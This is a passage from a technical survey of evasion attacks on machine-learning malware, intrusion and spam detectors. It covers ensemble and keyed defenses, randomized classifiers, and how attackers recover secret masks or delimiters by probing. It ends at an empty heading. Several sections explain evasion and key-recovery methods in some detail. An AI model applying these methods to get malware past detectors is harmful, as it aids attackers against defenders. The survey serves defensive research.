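Nasr and colleagues measured the effect on Gmail's file-type model. They collected 20 million files from sources like those behind the original model, trained substitutes on them, and attacked 1,130 test files, ten from each of 113 types. An attacker with the target's own parameters succeeded on 90% of files by changing ten bytes. An attacker with one substitute of the same design but a different random starting point succeeded on 35%. As the attacker trained more substitutes, the success rate rose and approached that of the direct attack.

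The researchers then tried to make the private model differ from anything an attacker would train. They changed its architecture and, separately, changed which parts of the file it reads and kept those positions secret. They also tried "similarity unpairing", which trains the public model so that the changes that mislead it most point in a different direction from those that mislead the private model. Each measure worked fairly well against an attacker with a single substitute model. But the attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker knew the method and could train substitutes the same way, and they succeeded more often as the number of substitutes grew. An attacker with enough substitutes (the researchers trained up to 4,096) defeated the secret positions more than 90% of the time. The attacker could also reduce this work by sending probe files to find out roughly where the model was reading.

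Scrambling the input with a secret key worked much better. An attacker who trained 512 substitutes, each with its own key, and changed 50 bytes succeeded on 20% of files. Some of those successes may not be due to transfer, since changing many bytes at random also causes errors. An attacker can average over enough random starting points and reading positions to resemble the target, but models with different keys apparently have too little in common for this to work. But an attacker who queries the target directly does better than one who relies on substitutes.

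### Different designs, different features, different errors

Designers usually vary a model's architecture and features because they can choose both. But a vote depends only on the members' verdicts. It stops an attack if enough members still flag the altered file, so differences in architecture or features help only if they make members more likely to do so. Choosing a model at random also relies on models still flagging the altered file, under a condition that a later section makes exact.

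Differences in architecture did little to stop altered samples from fooling other models in a large test on network traffic. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) trained fifteen intrusion detectors, including decision trees, forests, linear models and neural networks, on summary records of network connections. Alatawi then used eight attack methods to alter malicious records until they evaded one of the neural networks, and tested the altered records on the other detectors.

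Three ensembles combined the nine best detectors. The altered records evaded detection 60% of the time when the ensemble used a majority vote, 55% when it averaged probabilities, and 52% when another model learned to combine the detectors' outputs. The average for single detectors was 56% according to the body of the paper, though its abstract gives 41%. Two single detectors, a neural network and a set of boosted trees, were evaded less often than any of the ensembles.

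None of these attacks was adaptive, so an attack aimed at the ensemble's vote could do more damage. But Alatawi built the attacks using one of the ensemble's nine members, which gave the attacker a small advantage. Alatawi also edited the records directly, without checking that real traffic could produce them.

The best defense in the same study was also the least varied, an ensemble made entirely of boosted trees. Alatawi trained it on both ordinary and altered records, and only 3% of the altered test records evaded it. But the same eight attacks, built on the same network, produced the altered records for both training and testing. A separate classifier could identify with 97% accuracy which of the eight attacks had produced a record, so the attacks leave recognizable marks. The ensemble may have learned to spot those marks, which a different attack might not leave.

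*A Multi-Task Mixture of Experts Framework for Malware Classification* (Jithin S., Anvin Mariya P. B. and colleagues, 2026) also varies architecture. It uses a mixture of experts, in which a gate sets how much each of several networks contributes to the classification of a file. The study compared three versions on 66,400 Windows programs. The first had three identical experts, the second had three experts with different layouts, and the third had a separate gate for each of its three tasks (detecting malware, naming its family, and recognizing compressed or "packed" files). The third version, whose experts share one layout, performed best, with a combined detection rate of 97.44%. Its gates and training method also differed from the second version's, so the different layouts may not be why the second did worse. The robustness test was not adaptive, because it used a tool that rewrites programs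 without consulting the detector.

Differences between the models' features have a more direct effect, because editing a feature that a model doesn't use cannot change its classification. The attacker can respond by editing more features, and the benefit shrinks quickly when the features overlap, as it did in Smutz and Stavrou's experiment with PDFs.

Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, gave ten classifiers different feature sets and consulted three at random for each decision. They chose the features by how much a trained model relied on them and how well its accuracy held up under added noise. An attack that always succeeded against a single classifier succeeded against this ensemble 32.5% of the time. The success rate was 51.5% when the researchers chose features unselectively, and 35.6% when they kept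 the selected features but consulted all ten classifiers every time, so the random draw contributed little.

These figures come from 600 artificial data points with ten features, a setting very different from malware detection. The feature sets also overlap heavily, since they range from the single top-ranked feature to all ten. The attack was a standard one that nobody had adapted to the ensemble. It was designed for classifiers with a simple, convex boundary, which an ensemble like this one need not have, so it may have failed because it was poorly suited to the ensemble.

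### Training models to fail differently

If it matters that models make different errors, a developer could try to train them to do so. Image recognition researchers tried this first, with discouraging results. *Ensembles of Weak Defenses Are Not Strong*, a 2017 paper by He and colleagues, examined two such ensembles. One combined several ways of simplifying an image before classifying it. The other combined a general classifier with specialists that each handle a subset of the labels. Each ensemble was meant to let one component detect an image that had fooled another. According to Li and Li, He and colleagues defeated both.

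Two years later, Pang and colleagues proposed a training method that rewards the members of an ensemble for disagreeing about the less likely labels. The members might all label a picture a cat, but one would rank "dog" second and another "frog". Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke this method and twelve other published defenses with attacks designed for each one. The method would also be of little use for a malware detector with only two labels, because members that agree on the first choice must also agree on the second.

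Li and Li carried the idea over to malware by a different route. They used adversarial training, which adds altered malware to the training data with the correct label. The model F learns by minimizing

L(F(x), y) + max L(F(x′), y)

where L measures the error, x is a training file with label y, and the maximum runs over every permitted alteration x′ of that file. Nobody can compute the true maximum for a neural network, so the developer has to use an actual attack in its place, and a model hardened against one attack may fall to another. Li and Li therefore ran four attacks on each file during training and kept the result with the highest error. They call this a mixture of attacks. The attacker can use a mixture too, and can repeat it for several rounds, starting each round from the previous result.

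The study compared six detectors, all built from small neural networks. The first three were an ordinary network and two networks hardened against a single attack each. The fourth was a single network hardened against the mixture of attacks. The fifth was an ensemble of five networks that trained together against the mixture and added up their weighted scores. The sixth was a "diversified" version of this ensemble, in which four members also each trained against a different attack and the fifth trained on unaltered files.

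Li and Li trained the detectors on two collections of Android apps, the older Drebin collection and a 2017 collection from the AndroZoo repository. They then attacked each detector with 26 methods, using 800 malicious apps from each collection. Ten methods follow the gradient, which indicates the edits that raise the detector's error fastest, and three combine such attacks. These thirteen are adaptive, since the attacker has full access to each detector and its defenses. Four others don't use gradients, five disguise the app with a standard tool, and four transfer samples built against the other detectors.

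The table shows the percentage of malicious apps detected, and the end of each block shows the percentage of benign apps wrongly flagged. "Imitation" copies traits from benign apps and keeps the best of 30 attempts. The "strongest mixture" is the repeated version plus a fifth attack that moves samples towards regions where benign apps are common.

| | Ordinary network | Single hardened network | Ensemble | Diversified ensemble |
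|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drebin** | | | | |
| No attack | 96.6 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.3 |
| Imitation | 10.6 | 80.4 | 83.0 | 77.8 |
| Strongest mixture | 0 | 63.1 | 36.1 | 51.0 |
| Strongest mixture, transferred | 23.1 | 94.2 | 97.3 | 96.9 |
| Benign apps flagged | 0.3 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| **AndroZoo** | | | | |
| No attack | 97.8 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 98.1 |
| Imitation | 0 | 22.9 | 48.9 | 46.3 |
| Strongest mixture | 0.6 | 19.1 | 36.5 | 30.1 |
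| Strongest mixture, transferred | 3.5 | 85.6 | 93.9 | 97.2 |
| Benign apps flagged | 0.5 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 3.7 |

On Drebin, the single network hardened by adversarial training detected at least 90% of the malware under 19 of the 26 attacks, while most of the gradient attacks reduced the ordinary network's detection rate to zero or close to it.

The ensemble's own contribution is much less clear. Against the strongest mixture on Drebin, it detected 36.1% of the malware, while the single hardened network detected 63.1%. On AndroZoo, the ensemble detected more malware than the single network, but it also wrongly flagged twice as many benign apps. Some of its advantage there may therefore come from flagging more apps overall. Li and Li did not compare the detectors at equal false positive rates.

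They conclude that an ensemble helps when its members already resist the attack, and that its effect is unpredictable when they don't. Their supporting theorem measures a model's error as the gap between its score and an ideal model's. If the members' errors are not negatively correlated, the ensemble's squared error is at least that of its best member divided by the number of members. Five members can therefore cut the squared error to a fifth of the best member's at most, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a reduction close to that.

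A simple model shows what stands in the way. Suppose an attack shifts every member's score by a shared amount b, and each member also has an independent error of its own with variance s². The mean squared error of the average of n members is then

b² + s²/n

More members shrink the second term and leave the first alone. Copying the traits that every model rewards increases b.

Li and Li also measured the correlation between members' scores on altered apps from Drebin. Under the strongest mixture, the average was 0.18 in the plain ensemble and 0.39 in the diversified one. Under imitation, it was 0.40 and 0.56. By this measure, diversifying the ensemble made its members more alike, yet the diversified ensemble detected more of the strongest attack. Correlation is a poor guide here because it subtracts each member's average score and so removes the shared shift b. Two members can therefore have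 a correlation of zero even if both label every altered app benign.

The researchers also sent 800 apps, altered to evade the diversified ensemble, to VirusTotal. Most of the altered apps triggered fewer than 25 of its more than 70 scanners, whereas only about 1% of the originals had triggered fewer than 24. No app evaded all the scanners. Kaspersky, ESET and F-Secure detected almost as many of the altered apps as of the originals, while McAfee, Comodo and Symantec missed many more.

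This may be weaker evidence of transfer to commercial products than it looks, because many of the altered apps may have been broken. A scanner that doesn't flag a broken app hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Li and Li tested ten of the apps, chosen at random, in an emulator and excluded two whose originals did not run either. Of the other eight, three worked, two installed but failed to run, and three could not be installed.

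### A sequence that works like a veto

Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) argue in *DeepTrust* that combining scores is itself the weakness. If an ensemble averages its members' scores, the attacker only has to lower that average. DeepTrust instead runs its networks one after another, and one of them decides alone. It trains the networks differently so that they will represent the same app in different ways.

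They tested the idea by pairing an ordinary network with each of four partners. Two partners used adversarial training, and the other two used label smoothing, which replaces the labels 0 and 1 with less extreme values. The sequence uses the partner's decision if the partner's score is at least 0.75. Otherwise, it uses the ordinary network's decision if that network's score is at least 0.5, and the partner's decision if not. The table shows the share of malware detected after an attacker had changed up to 25 features. The ordinary network alone detected 15.3%.

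| Partner | Correlation with the ordinary network | Partner alone | Sequence | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light label smoothing | 0.97 | 20.6% | 23.4% | 15.8% |
| Heavier label smoothing | 0.93 | 16.4% | 22.2% | 14.7% |
| Adversarial training, up to 75 changes | 0.82 | 31.4% | 40.1% | 21.3% |
| Adversarial training, up to 100 changes | 0.87 | 37.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

Averaging was worse than using the partner alone every time. The best result came from the sequence whose members were least correlated, which Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues take as support for their hypothesis.

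With a cutoff of 0.5 for the final label, the sequence is just a veto vote, because it flags an app exactly when at least one of the two networks scores it 0.5 or higher. The experiment therefore mostly compares a veto with an average. The veto raised more false alarms. For the best pair, it wrongly flagged 1.7% of benign apps, compared with 0.5% for the average.

The last row also contains a contradiction. A veto detects everything its members detect, but the published detection rate on unaltered malware is 82.2% for the sequence and 84.2% for its partner alone. If the sequence results in the last two rows were swapped, correcting them would remove the contradiction, and the sequence would beat its partner in all four rows. But the best sequence would then be the one with the strongest partner, at a correlation of 0.87, which would weaken the evidence that dissimilarity helps.

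The full version of DeepTrust adds an anomaly detector and uses two adversarially trained networks, one hardened more strongly than the other. In 2025 it won the contest for robust Android malware detection at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. It wrongly flagged just under 1% of benign apps and detected 78.3% of unaltered malware, 43.3% after 25 feature changes and 19.9% after 100. The runner-up, the hardened version of Drebin by Demontis and colleagues, detected 5.4% after 100 changes. On its own, DeepTrust's more strongly hardened network detected 47.0% after 25 changes and 12.4% after 100, but it wrongly flagged 1.7% of benign apps, which would have disqualified it.

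The contest used the same attack on every entry. The attack tries many combinations of edits and keeps those that lower the detector's reported score, without using any knowledge of how the detector works. DeepTrust's score can jump when a different network takes over the decision, which may mislead this kind of search. An attacker who knew about the sequence of networks could train a substitute for each one and lower both scores together, but Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues did not test this.

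### Why some studies find little transfer

Differences in attackers' effort explain much of the disagreement between studies. Nasr and colleagues would have reported modest transfer if they had stopped after one substitute model. In Li and Li's results for Drebin, the ensemble detected 97.3% of the apps altered with the strongest mixture of attacks to evade other detectors, but only 36.1% when the same mixture targeted the ensemble itself. Effort may also explain why Salman and colleagues' three dissimilar detectors failed almost independently, since each attack targeted only one of them.

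The choice of attack also matters. In Alatawi's study, two methods that follow the neural network's gradient evaded the ensembles 98% and 95% of the time, while two others succeeded only 13% and 9% of the time. DeepFool was among the three attacks that transferred best, even though it looks for small changes. Attacks that make the smallest possible change might be expected to transfer badly, because they stop just past the boundary of the model they were built on.

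Transfer also depends on how weak the target model is. Samples that Li and Li built against other detectors evaded the ordinary network far more often than they evaded the hardened ones. A study that tests transfer only on undefended models will therefore find high transfer rates.

Models that share features are more likely to be fooled by the same altered sample. Alatawi's detectors all use the same connection records, and the four members of Dautartas and colleagues' ensemble all depend on the same table of imports. Gmail's keyed model instead takes a scrambled version of the bytes as input, and a substitute model with another key receives a different version. When a detector is replaced over time, a new model that uses the old features may share the old model's failures.

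Studies also differ in which changes they let the attacker make. DeepTrust's 19.9% comes from a part of the contest where the attacker could edit the list of features directly. In another part, the attacker had to modify real apps with a tool and discard any edit that caused errors when rebuilding the app. The limit was again 100 features, but DeepTrust detected 77.7% of the altered apps, almost as many as without an attack. DeepTrust was not an official entry in that part. The best official entry detected 35.8%.

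Tight limits on how an attacker can alter a sample protect a detector only if they rule out the changes that work. Dautartas and colleagues allowed themselves 20 additions and no removals, and that was enough because the additions they could make were the ones that pushed all four classifiers toward a benign label.

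## Secret feature subsets and keyed detectors

Keyed detectors rely on a random number that the defender keeps private and leaves fixed after set-up. An attacker can't reproduce this number, even by collecting the same public data as the defender and training thousands of substitute models.

The idea comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a system should remain secure even if an enemy learns everything about it except a key. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply this principle to machine learning. They consider it unreasonable to assume that the algorithm will stay secret, but they accept a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't learn anything about it by sending queries. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector that the defender adds to a model's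 output. An attacker who knows what the output would have been without the vector can subtract it from the output they receive to recover the vector.

### What can serve as a key

A designer can use a key to make almost any choice in building a classifier, such as which features it uses, which examples it trains on or which parts of a file it reads. The number of possible keys can easily be large. For example, there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 features out of 100.

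That number is a poor measure of security, though. Decrypting a message with a key that is wrong by one bit produces garbage, but a classifier trained with the wrong key still gives mostly the same verdicts as one trained with the right key, because both have learned the same task. An attacker may therefore succeed without the key by making a file that passes under most keys.

The defender can't fix this by making the keys produce very different detectors. When two detectors disagree about a file, one of them is wrong. The defender wants them to disagree about altered malware, but if they disagree about ordinary files, some keys give a less accurate detector than others.

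### Anagram and its secret mask

The polymorphic blending attack had defeated PAYL, a network detector that counts bytes. In 2006, Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, two of whom had helped design PAYL, proposed a successor. *Anagram* looked at longer byte sequences, called n-grams, where n is the number of bytes.

During training, Anagram slides a window of n bytes along each normal packet and records every distinct sequence it finds. It stores them in a Bloom filter, a compact table that can report whether an item is probably in the collection without storing the item itself. It then scores a new packet by the share of its sequences that are missing from the table:

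score = unseen sequences / all sequences

A second table holds sequences from known attacks and viruses. If an unseen sequence also appears there, it counts five times as much.

Anagram doesn't count how often a sequence occurs, because most long sequences are so rare that even a long training period gives poor estimates of their frequencies. Wang and colleagues compared detection with and without these counts on traffic to a web server at Columbia University's computer science department, training on 90 hours of traffic and testing on the next 72. The table shows the lowest false positive rate, as a share of packets, at which each version detected all of a small set of real worms and other attacks. These rates don't include the benefit of Anagram's second table.

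| Sequence length | Frequencies | Seen or unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bytes | 30.4% | 0.021% |
| 5 bytes | 0.089% | 0.006% |
| 7 bytes | 0.308% | 0.009% |

On this server, a false alarm rate of 0.01% meant about one false alarm an hour. Each figure is based on the threshold that suited these attacks, so a new attack might need a lower threshold and cause more false alarms.

The researchers also adapted the blending attack to Anagram by padding the malicious packets with long web addresses from the target site, which consist of normal sequences. In the version with the most room for padding, 1,191 of a packet's 1,460 bytes were padding, and the rest held the encrypted exploit and the code to decrypt it. Anagram still detected every variant, although in the worst case this required a threshold with a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

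A more careful attacker might make the exploit itself look normal, or dilute it further. To make this harder, Wang and colleagues added a secret mask, a random string of 100 zeros and ones that Anagram repeats along the packet. The mask splits the packet into two parts, the bytes under the ones and the bytes under the zeros. Anagram scores each part separately and uses the higher score.

Suppose the threshold is 15% and a packet has 200 sequences, 20 of them unseen. Its overall score is 10%, so it passes. If the mask splits the packet into equal halves and 18 of the unseen sequences fall into one half, that half scores 18% and Anagram flags the packet. An attacker who doesn't know the mask can't ensure that the unseen sequences divide evenly. Spreading them thinly across the packet would work against most masks, but only if the exploit still works when broken up that way.

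A completely random mask performed poorly because it broke up the sequences Anagram needs to recognize, so the researchers required every run of zeros or ones to be at least ten positions long, and neither part to be more than twice the size of the other. They tested ten masks for each sequence length. On average, the false positive rate was comparable to that of unmasked Anagram, but it varied more from mask to mask, especially for short sequences.

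These tests measured the mask's drawbacks. They give no evidence that it stops an attack, because plain Anagram had already caught the adapted blending attack. The researchers do report that secret splits stopped mimicry against PAYL, but they give no figures. For PAYL they trained a separate model for each part, which they say greatly increased the overhead.

Wang and colleagues also describe an attack that a mask would not stop, in which the attacker puts a single instruction in each packet and fills the rest with normal data. To catch it, Anagram would have to flag between 10% and 25% of all packets. They suggest sending the flagged packets to a closely monitored copy of the server instead of blocking them.

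### Recovering the mask

*Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) showed that an attacker who can send Anagram inputs of their choice for a short time can recover the mask. Pastrana Portillo (2014), in *Attacks Against Intrusion Detection Networks*, describes a two-phase attack of this kind. The attacker first builds a packet that is nearly anomalous, then uses it to find where the mask switches between zeros and ones.

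A simplified version of the attack shows why it works. The attacker adds unseen sequences to a normal packet until Anagram flags it, then removes the last one added. One part of the packet is now just below the threshold, and the other part is usually further below it. The attacker then inserts an unseen sequence at one position and resends the packet. If Anagram flags the packet, that position belongs to the part just below the threshold. Otherwise, it belongs to the other part. Repeating this for every position reveals the whole mask. Since each run is at least ten positions long, the attacker can first test every tenth position or so, then find the exact borders between runs.

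The paper also reports that evasion is easier when the attacker knows the mask than when Anagram has no mask at all. This is probably because the mask cuts the packet into runs of bytes. If a run is ten bytes long, only four of the seven-byte sequences that start in it fit inside it. The other six cross a cut, so Anagram never tests them in their original form. An attacker who knows where the cuts are can place the suspicious sequences across them. The paper discusses a simple countermeasure to the recovery attack.

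### Secret word boundaries

Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) based their design on Kerckhoffs' principle. They built an ordinary anomaly detector for network payloads, added a key to its detection algorithm, and presented a proof of concept in which the key prevented a mimicry attack. Mrdovic and Drazenovic's KIDS (Keyed Intrusion Detection System, 2010) uses the same idea.

The key in KIDS is a set of delimiters, the characters at which the detector splits a payload into words. With the usual delimiters "=" and "&", the text "name=anna&id=7" splits into "name", "anna", "id" and "7". If the secret delimiters are "a" and "d", the words are "n", "me=", "nn", "&i" and "=7". KIDS models normal traffic using these words. An attacker who wants to pad a payload with normal words doesn't know what the words are, and padding that looks normal under one set of delimiters may look strange under another.

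The mask only changes how Anagram tests a packet, while the delimiters in KIDS also shape the model that KIDS learns. An attacker with a perfect copy of the training traffic can't build the same model without knowing the delimiters.

But Tapiador and colleagues (2015) showed that the key is easy to recover if the attacker can send probes and get feedback on them. Their attacks covered two settings that differ in what the attacker can see, and needed only a small number of queries in both.

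The size of the key offers little protection here because an attacker can recover it piece by piece. If every delimiter is a single byte, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible sets, too many to guess. But an attacker who can construct a payload whose verdict depends on whether one particular byte is a delimiter can test all 256 bytes one at a time, in a few hundred queries. A good cipher prevents this because its output doesn't reveal whether a guessed key is partly correct.

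### Evasion without the key

An attacker doesn't need to recover the key. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) attacked random-subspace ensembles, whose members each use a random half of the features. The attacker knew nothing about the ensemble's inner workings and could only submit samples and see whether the ensemble accepted them. The attack first probes the ensemble, then generates new samples from the ones it accepted.

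Each ensemble had 50 linear members and decided by majority vote. The researchers tested the ensembles on artificial data, mouse movements of humans and bots, phishing pages, and two pairs of handwritten digits in which one digit served as the malicious class. The ensembles accepted between 93% and 99.6% of the attack samples. A single linear model performed about the same, with an average difference of one percentage point.

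The researchers then gave the attacker a way to avoid disagreement among the members. The attacker trains their own ensemble on the answers to the probes and keeps only the samples on which that ensemble's members strongly agree. Sethi and colleagues measured the effect with the same agreement scale and 0.5 cutoff as Smutz and Stavrou's "uncertain" verdict for PDFs. The table shows how many samples would have triggered such a warning before and after this filtering.

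| Data | Accepted by the ensemble | Warnings, unfiltered | Warnings, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 98.0% | 28% | 1% |
| Mouse movements | 99.6% | 19% | 0.2% |
| Phishing pages | 97.8% | 62% | 19% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 92.8% | 73% | 22% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 96.5% | 66% | 16% |

Filtering also raised the acceptance rate to 99.9% on all five datasets, even though the attacker never found out which features any member used. Hiding the score, as Smutz and Stavrou recommended for PDFrate, would not have helped either, because the attack didn't use it.

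However, the attacker in these experiments had an easier task than a malware writer. Any sample the ensemble accepted counted as a success, even if it did nothing malicious. An attacker who has to keep a particular piece of malware working can't change its features freely. The results show that an attacker can learn from a detector's verdicts which region of feature space it accepts, but they don't show that working malware can reach that region.

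Sethi and colleagues also tried giving random answers, with probabilities that depended on the members' votes. This reduced the attack's success by 22.9% on average, but the attack recovered most of that loss when the attacker submitted each probe five times and trusted only unanimous acceptances.

They propose instead to keep half of the features out of the detector, in reserve. Probes can't reveal how the defender would use these features, because no verdict depends on them. Accuracy fell by 2 to 4.6 percentage points on the three real datasets where it changed. The attack still evaded the deployed model 99% of the time, but a second model, trained on the reserved features, accepted only 32% of the attack samples on the two digit datasets and 47% on phishing pages. On the other two datasets it accepted about two thirds. The defender could use such a model to notice the attack and to replace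 the first model.

The reserve only works once, since attackers can start probing the second model as soon as it makes decisions. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, the defender must also assume that the attacker knows a reserve exists. The attacker could then imitate benign samples on every feature, including those that don't seem to affect the verdict. That takes more changes, some of which may be impossible with malware.

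### Why verdicts leak the secret

A secret protects a detector only if it affects some verdicts, and those verdicts are evidence about the secret. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possible keys. Identifying a key with K possible values therefore takes at least log₂ K answers in general, and an attacker who chooses queries well may not need many more.

Anagram's mask has far fewer possible values than its length suggests. A string of 100 zeros and ones has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, but because every run must be at least ten positions long, there are fewer than 4.5 million different ways to split the packet. About 22 well-chosen yes-or-no answers could identify the one in use. An attacker with a good model of the site's normal traffic could record a few dozen verdicts and then check every possible mask against them on a laptop, without sending anything more.

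Designers of keyed defenses disagree about whether the attacker can see these answers. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a keyed image classifier and assumes that the attacker can observe its output for every input. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) assumes that the attacker cannot observe the model's output under the correct key. The second assumption excludes the attacks on Anagram and KIDS.

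Whether an attacker can see the detector's decisions depends on the product. A spammer can open an account with an email provider and see which messages arrive. An intrusion detector may send alerts only to its operator, so the attacker learns nothing unless somebody blocks the connection. Limiting the number of queries also reduces what an attacker can learn. Probing may also attract attention, since finding Anagram's mask requires sending packets that trigger the detector.

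Coarser feedback slows the attacker down but doesn't stop information from leaking. A score with a thousand possible values can carry about ten times as much information as an accept-or-reject verdict, but Sethi and colleagues needed only the verdicts. The attack on network detectors in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) was designed for the same kind of feedback.

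The defender can also change the key before the attacker has finished recovering it. If recovery takes 300 probes and the attacker can safely send ten an hour, the key has to change more often than every 30 hours. Anagram's mask is easy to change because the same table of sequences works with any mask, so it meets Carlini and colleagues' first condition, easy replacement, but fails the second. New delimiters in KIDS require a new model, and the keyed image classifier in *Block-wise Image Transformation* also needs retraining for every new key. Even after the key changes, the attacker's knowledge of what normal traffic looks like remains useful.

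### Protecting many sites or one

Giving every site its own key can stop an attacker from preparing one file that works everywhere. In Anagram, each sensor draws its own mask. *The Taboo Trap* (2018), which proposes a keyed detector for altered inputs to neural networks, suggests that a vendor could sell differently keyed versions for the mass market and for industry. Attackers who bought and studied the mass-market version would then not learn how to evade the industrial one.

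Suppose 1,000 sites run the same product, and an attacker has prepared a file that evades one copy. If all the sites share a key, the file evades all 1,000 copies. If each site has its own key and the file has a 30% chance of evading any other copy, it evades about 300, which may still be enough for an attacker spreading ransomware.

The 30% again depends on transferability, and different keys don't guarantee a low figure. If two sites each draw 50 of the same 100 features at random, they will share about 25, or half of the features each one uses. With an ensemble of 50 such models at each site, the difference almost disappears. The chance that all 50 members omit a particular feature is 1 in 2⁵⁰, so both ensembles will use practically every feature, and the random differences between their members will mostly average out. Keys matter more in Gmail's file-type model, where attacks built on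 differently keyed substitutes mostly failed.

Separate keys give much less protection to a site that an attacker has singled out. They stop the attacker from rehearsing on another copy of the product, so the attacker has to probe the site's own detector, where the operator may notice and can limit the number of attempts. But if the attacker can send enough probes and see the results, separate keys don't help.

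## Choosing a model at random for each decision

Probing works against a keyed detector because the same hidden model produces every verdict. A randomized ensemble has M trained models and draws one for each decision, choosing model i with probability αᵢ, so there is no single hidden model to recover. The attacker may know every model and every probability, but not which model will be drawn next. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) calls such an attacker an oblivious adversary.

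An altered file's chance of evading the ensemble is the total probability of choosing a model it fools. If three models are chosen with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a file that fools the first and third gets through 70% of the time.

Suppose there are two models, and every change the attacker can make fools exactly one of them. If the defender always uses the same model, the attacker makes the change that fools it and succeeds every time. If the defender uses model 1 with probability p and model 2 otherwise, a change aimed at model 1 succeeds with probability p, and one aimed at model 2 succeeds with probability 1 − p. The attacker picks whichever is more likely to succeed, so the defender does best with p = 0.5, which limits the attacker's success rate to 50%. Game theorists call choosing at random with fixed probabilities a mixed strategy.

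The attacker also has a reason to mix. If they always made the same change, the defender could switch to the model that catches it. When both sides toss a fair coin, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a mixed Nash equilibrium. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proved that a wide class of contests between classifiers and attackers has at least an approximate equilibrium of this kind. It also showed that random choice brings no benefit when nobody attacks, because some single model then does as well as any mix.

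A veto vote of the same two models would catch every file in this example because one of them always flags it. The random draw catches only half, but it runs one model per decision instead of two. Its false positive rate is the average of the two models' rates, while a veto's can be as high as their sum.

### Making evasion a gamble

*Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2008) gives a different reason to randomize, which depends on how much effort evasion takes. In its example, the defender tosses a coin to choose between a lenient model and a strict one. The attacker gains 5 if a malicious sample passes, but loses 3 by making a small change to it or 6 by making a large one. The small change gets the sample past the lenient model only, while the large change gets it past both.

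| Attacker's choice | Profit against the lenient model | Profit against the strict model | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small change | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Large change | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If an attacker knew that the lenient model would classify the sample, they would make the small change. When a coin toss picks the model, their best option is to leave the sample unchanged, so even the lenient model catches it.

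Any sample that evades the strict model also evades the lenient one. The strict model would deter the attacker on its own, but strict models tend to flag more benign files. Choosing between the two by coin toss causes those extra false alarms only half the time.

Biggio and colleagues tested the idea on SpamAssassin, using a public collection of about 75,000 emails. They trained 100 sets of weights for the filter's 619 rules, each on its own random sample of 1,000 emails. The simulated spammer knew all 100 sets and could lower the score of any rule. Each point removed reduced the spammer's payoff by 1, and each spam that passed again added 5.

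Without an attack, the filter missed 0.97% of the spam on average. It missed 19.55% when the spammer knew which set was in use, and 11.21% when the spammer knew only that each set was equally likely. The false positive rate was 0.69% in all three cases, because the spammer changed only spam and the filter never retrained.

The experiment covered a single round, in which drawing new weights for each email has the same effect as drawing one secret set at set-up, as a keyed detector does. The results are therefore equally good evidence for both defenses, which differ only once the attacker can learn from earlier verdicts.

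### Copying a randomized detector

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, studied what an attacker can learn from a classifier's verdicts. They first proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from data, an attacker can efficiently copy it to any desired accuracy by training a model of the same type on its verdicts. Copying is easier than the original learning task because at least one model of that type, the defender's own, fits the verdicts perfectly.

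A randomized ensemble gives inconsistent labels, which no single copy can fit. Let Δ be the share of inputs on which two models disagree, and p the probability that the defender uses model 1. The attacker's best copy imitates whichever model the defender uses more often. It is wrong when the two models disagree and the other one answers:

attacker's error = Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

If the models disagree on 10% of inputs, an even split gives the attacker's copy an error of 5%, and a 90:10 split gives it an error of 1%.

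Accurate models limit the copy's error because they can't disagree often. Two models that are wrong on 2% and 3% of inputs disagree on at most 5%, so the copy's error is at most 2.5%. Vorobeychik and Li saw the same effect on emails from the energy company Enron when they divided the features between two spam filters and chose between the filters at random. This made the defense harder to copy when the filters had little training data, but the advantage faded as more data made the filters more alike.

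They then asked which value of p is best for the defender. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the models' ordinary error rates, with model 2 at least as accurate, and let β, between 0 and 1, be the weight the defender gives to confusing the attacker rather than to being accurate. The defender should split evenly if

βΔ > (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂)

and should always use model 2 if the inequality points the other way. One might expect the odds to shift gradually towards the better model. But as p rises from 0 to 0.5, the gain and the loss both grow in a straight line, so the best value is at one end or the other.

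This calculation scores only the quality of the attacker's copy. To model the attack itself, Vorobeychik and Li distinguished two types. In a targeted attack, such as a phishing email written for one person, the attacker crafts an input that is certain to fool one model. It also fools the other model unless the two disagree, which happens with probability Δ. The defender should then always split evenly, however accurate each model is, and the attack succeeds with probability

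1 − Δ/2

With Δ at 10%, the attack succeeds 95% of the time, even though randomizing is the defender's best choice here. The formula uses disagreement on ordinary inputs to predict disagreement on altered ones, but fooling two models that rarely disagree about ordinary files might still take quite different edits. It also leaves out an attacker who looks for a single input that fools both models, which would succeed every time.

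An indiscriminate attack, such as bulk spam, tampers with many inputs without choosing them carefully. Against such an attack, the defender should usually run the more accurate model all the time, because the tampering's success hardly depends on which model classifies the input. One exception is when randomizing leads the attacker to target a model that is harder to tamper with.

### A defense that failed

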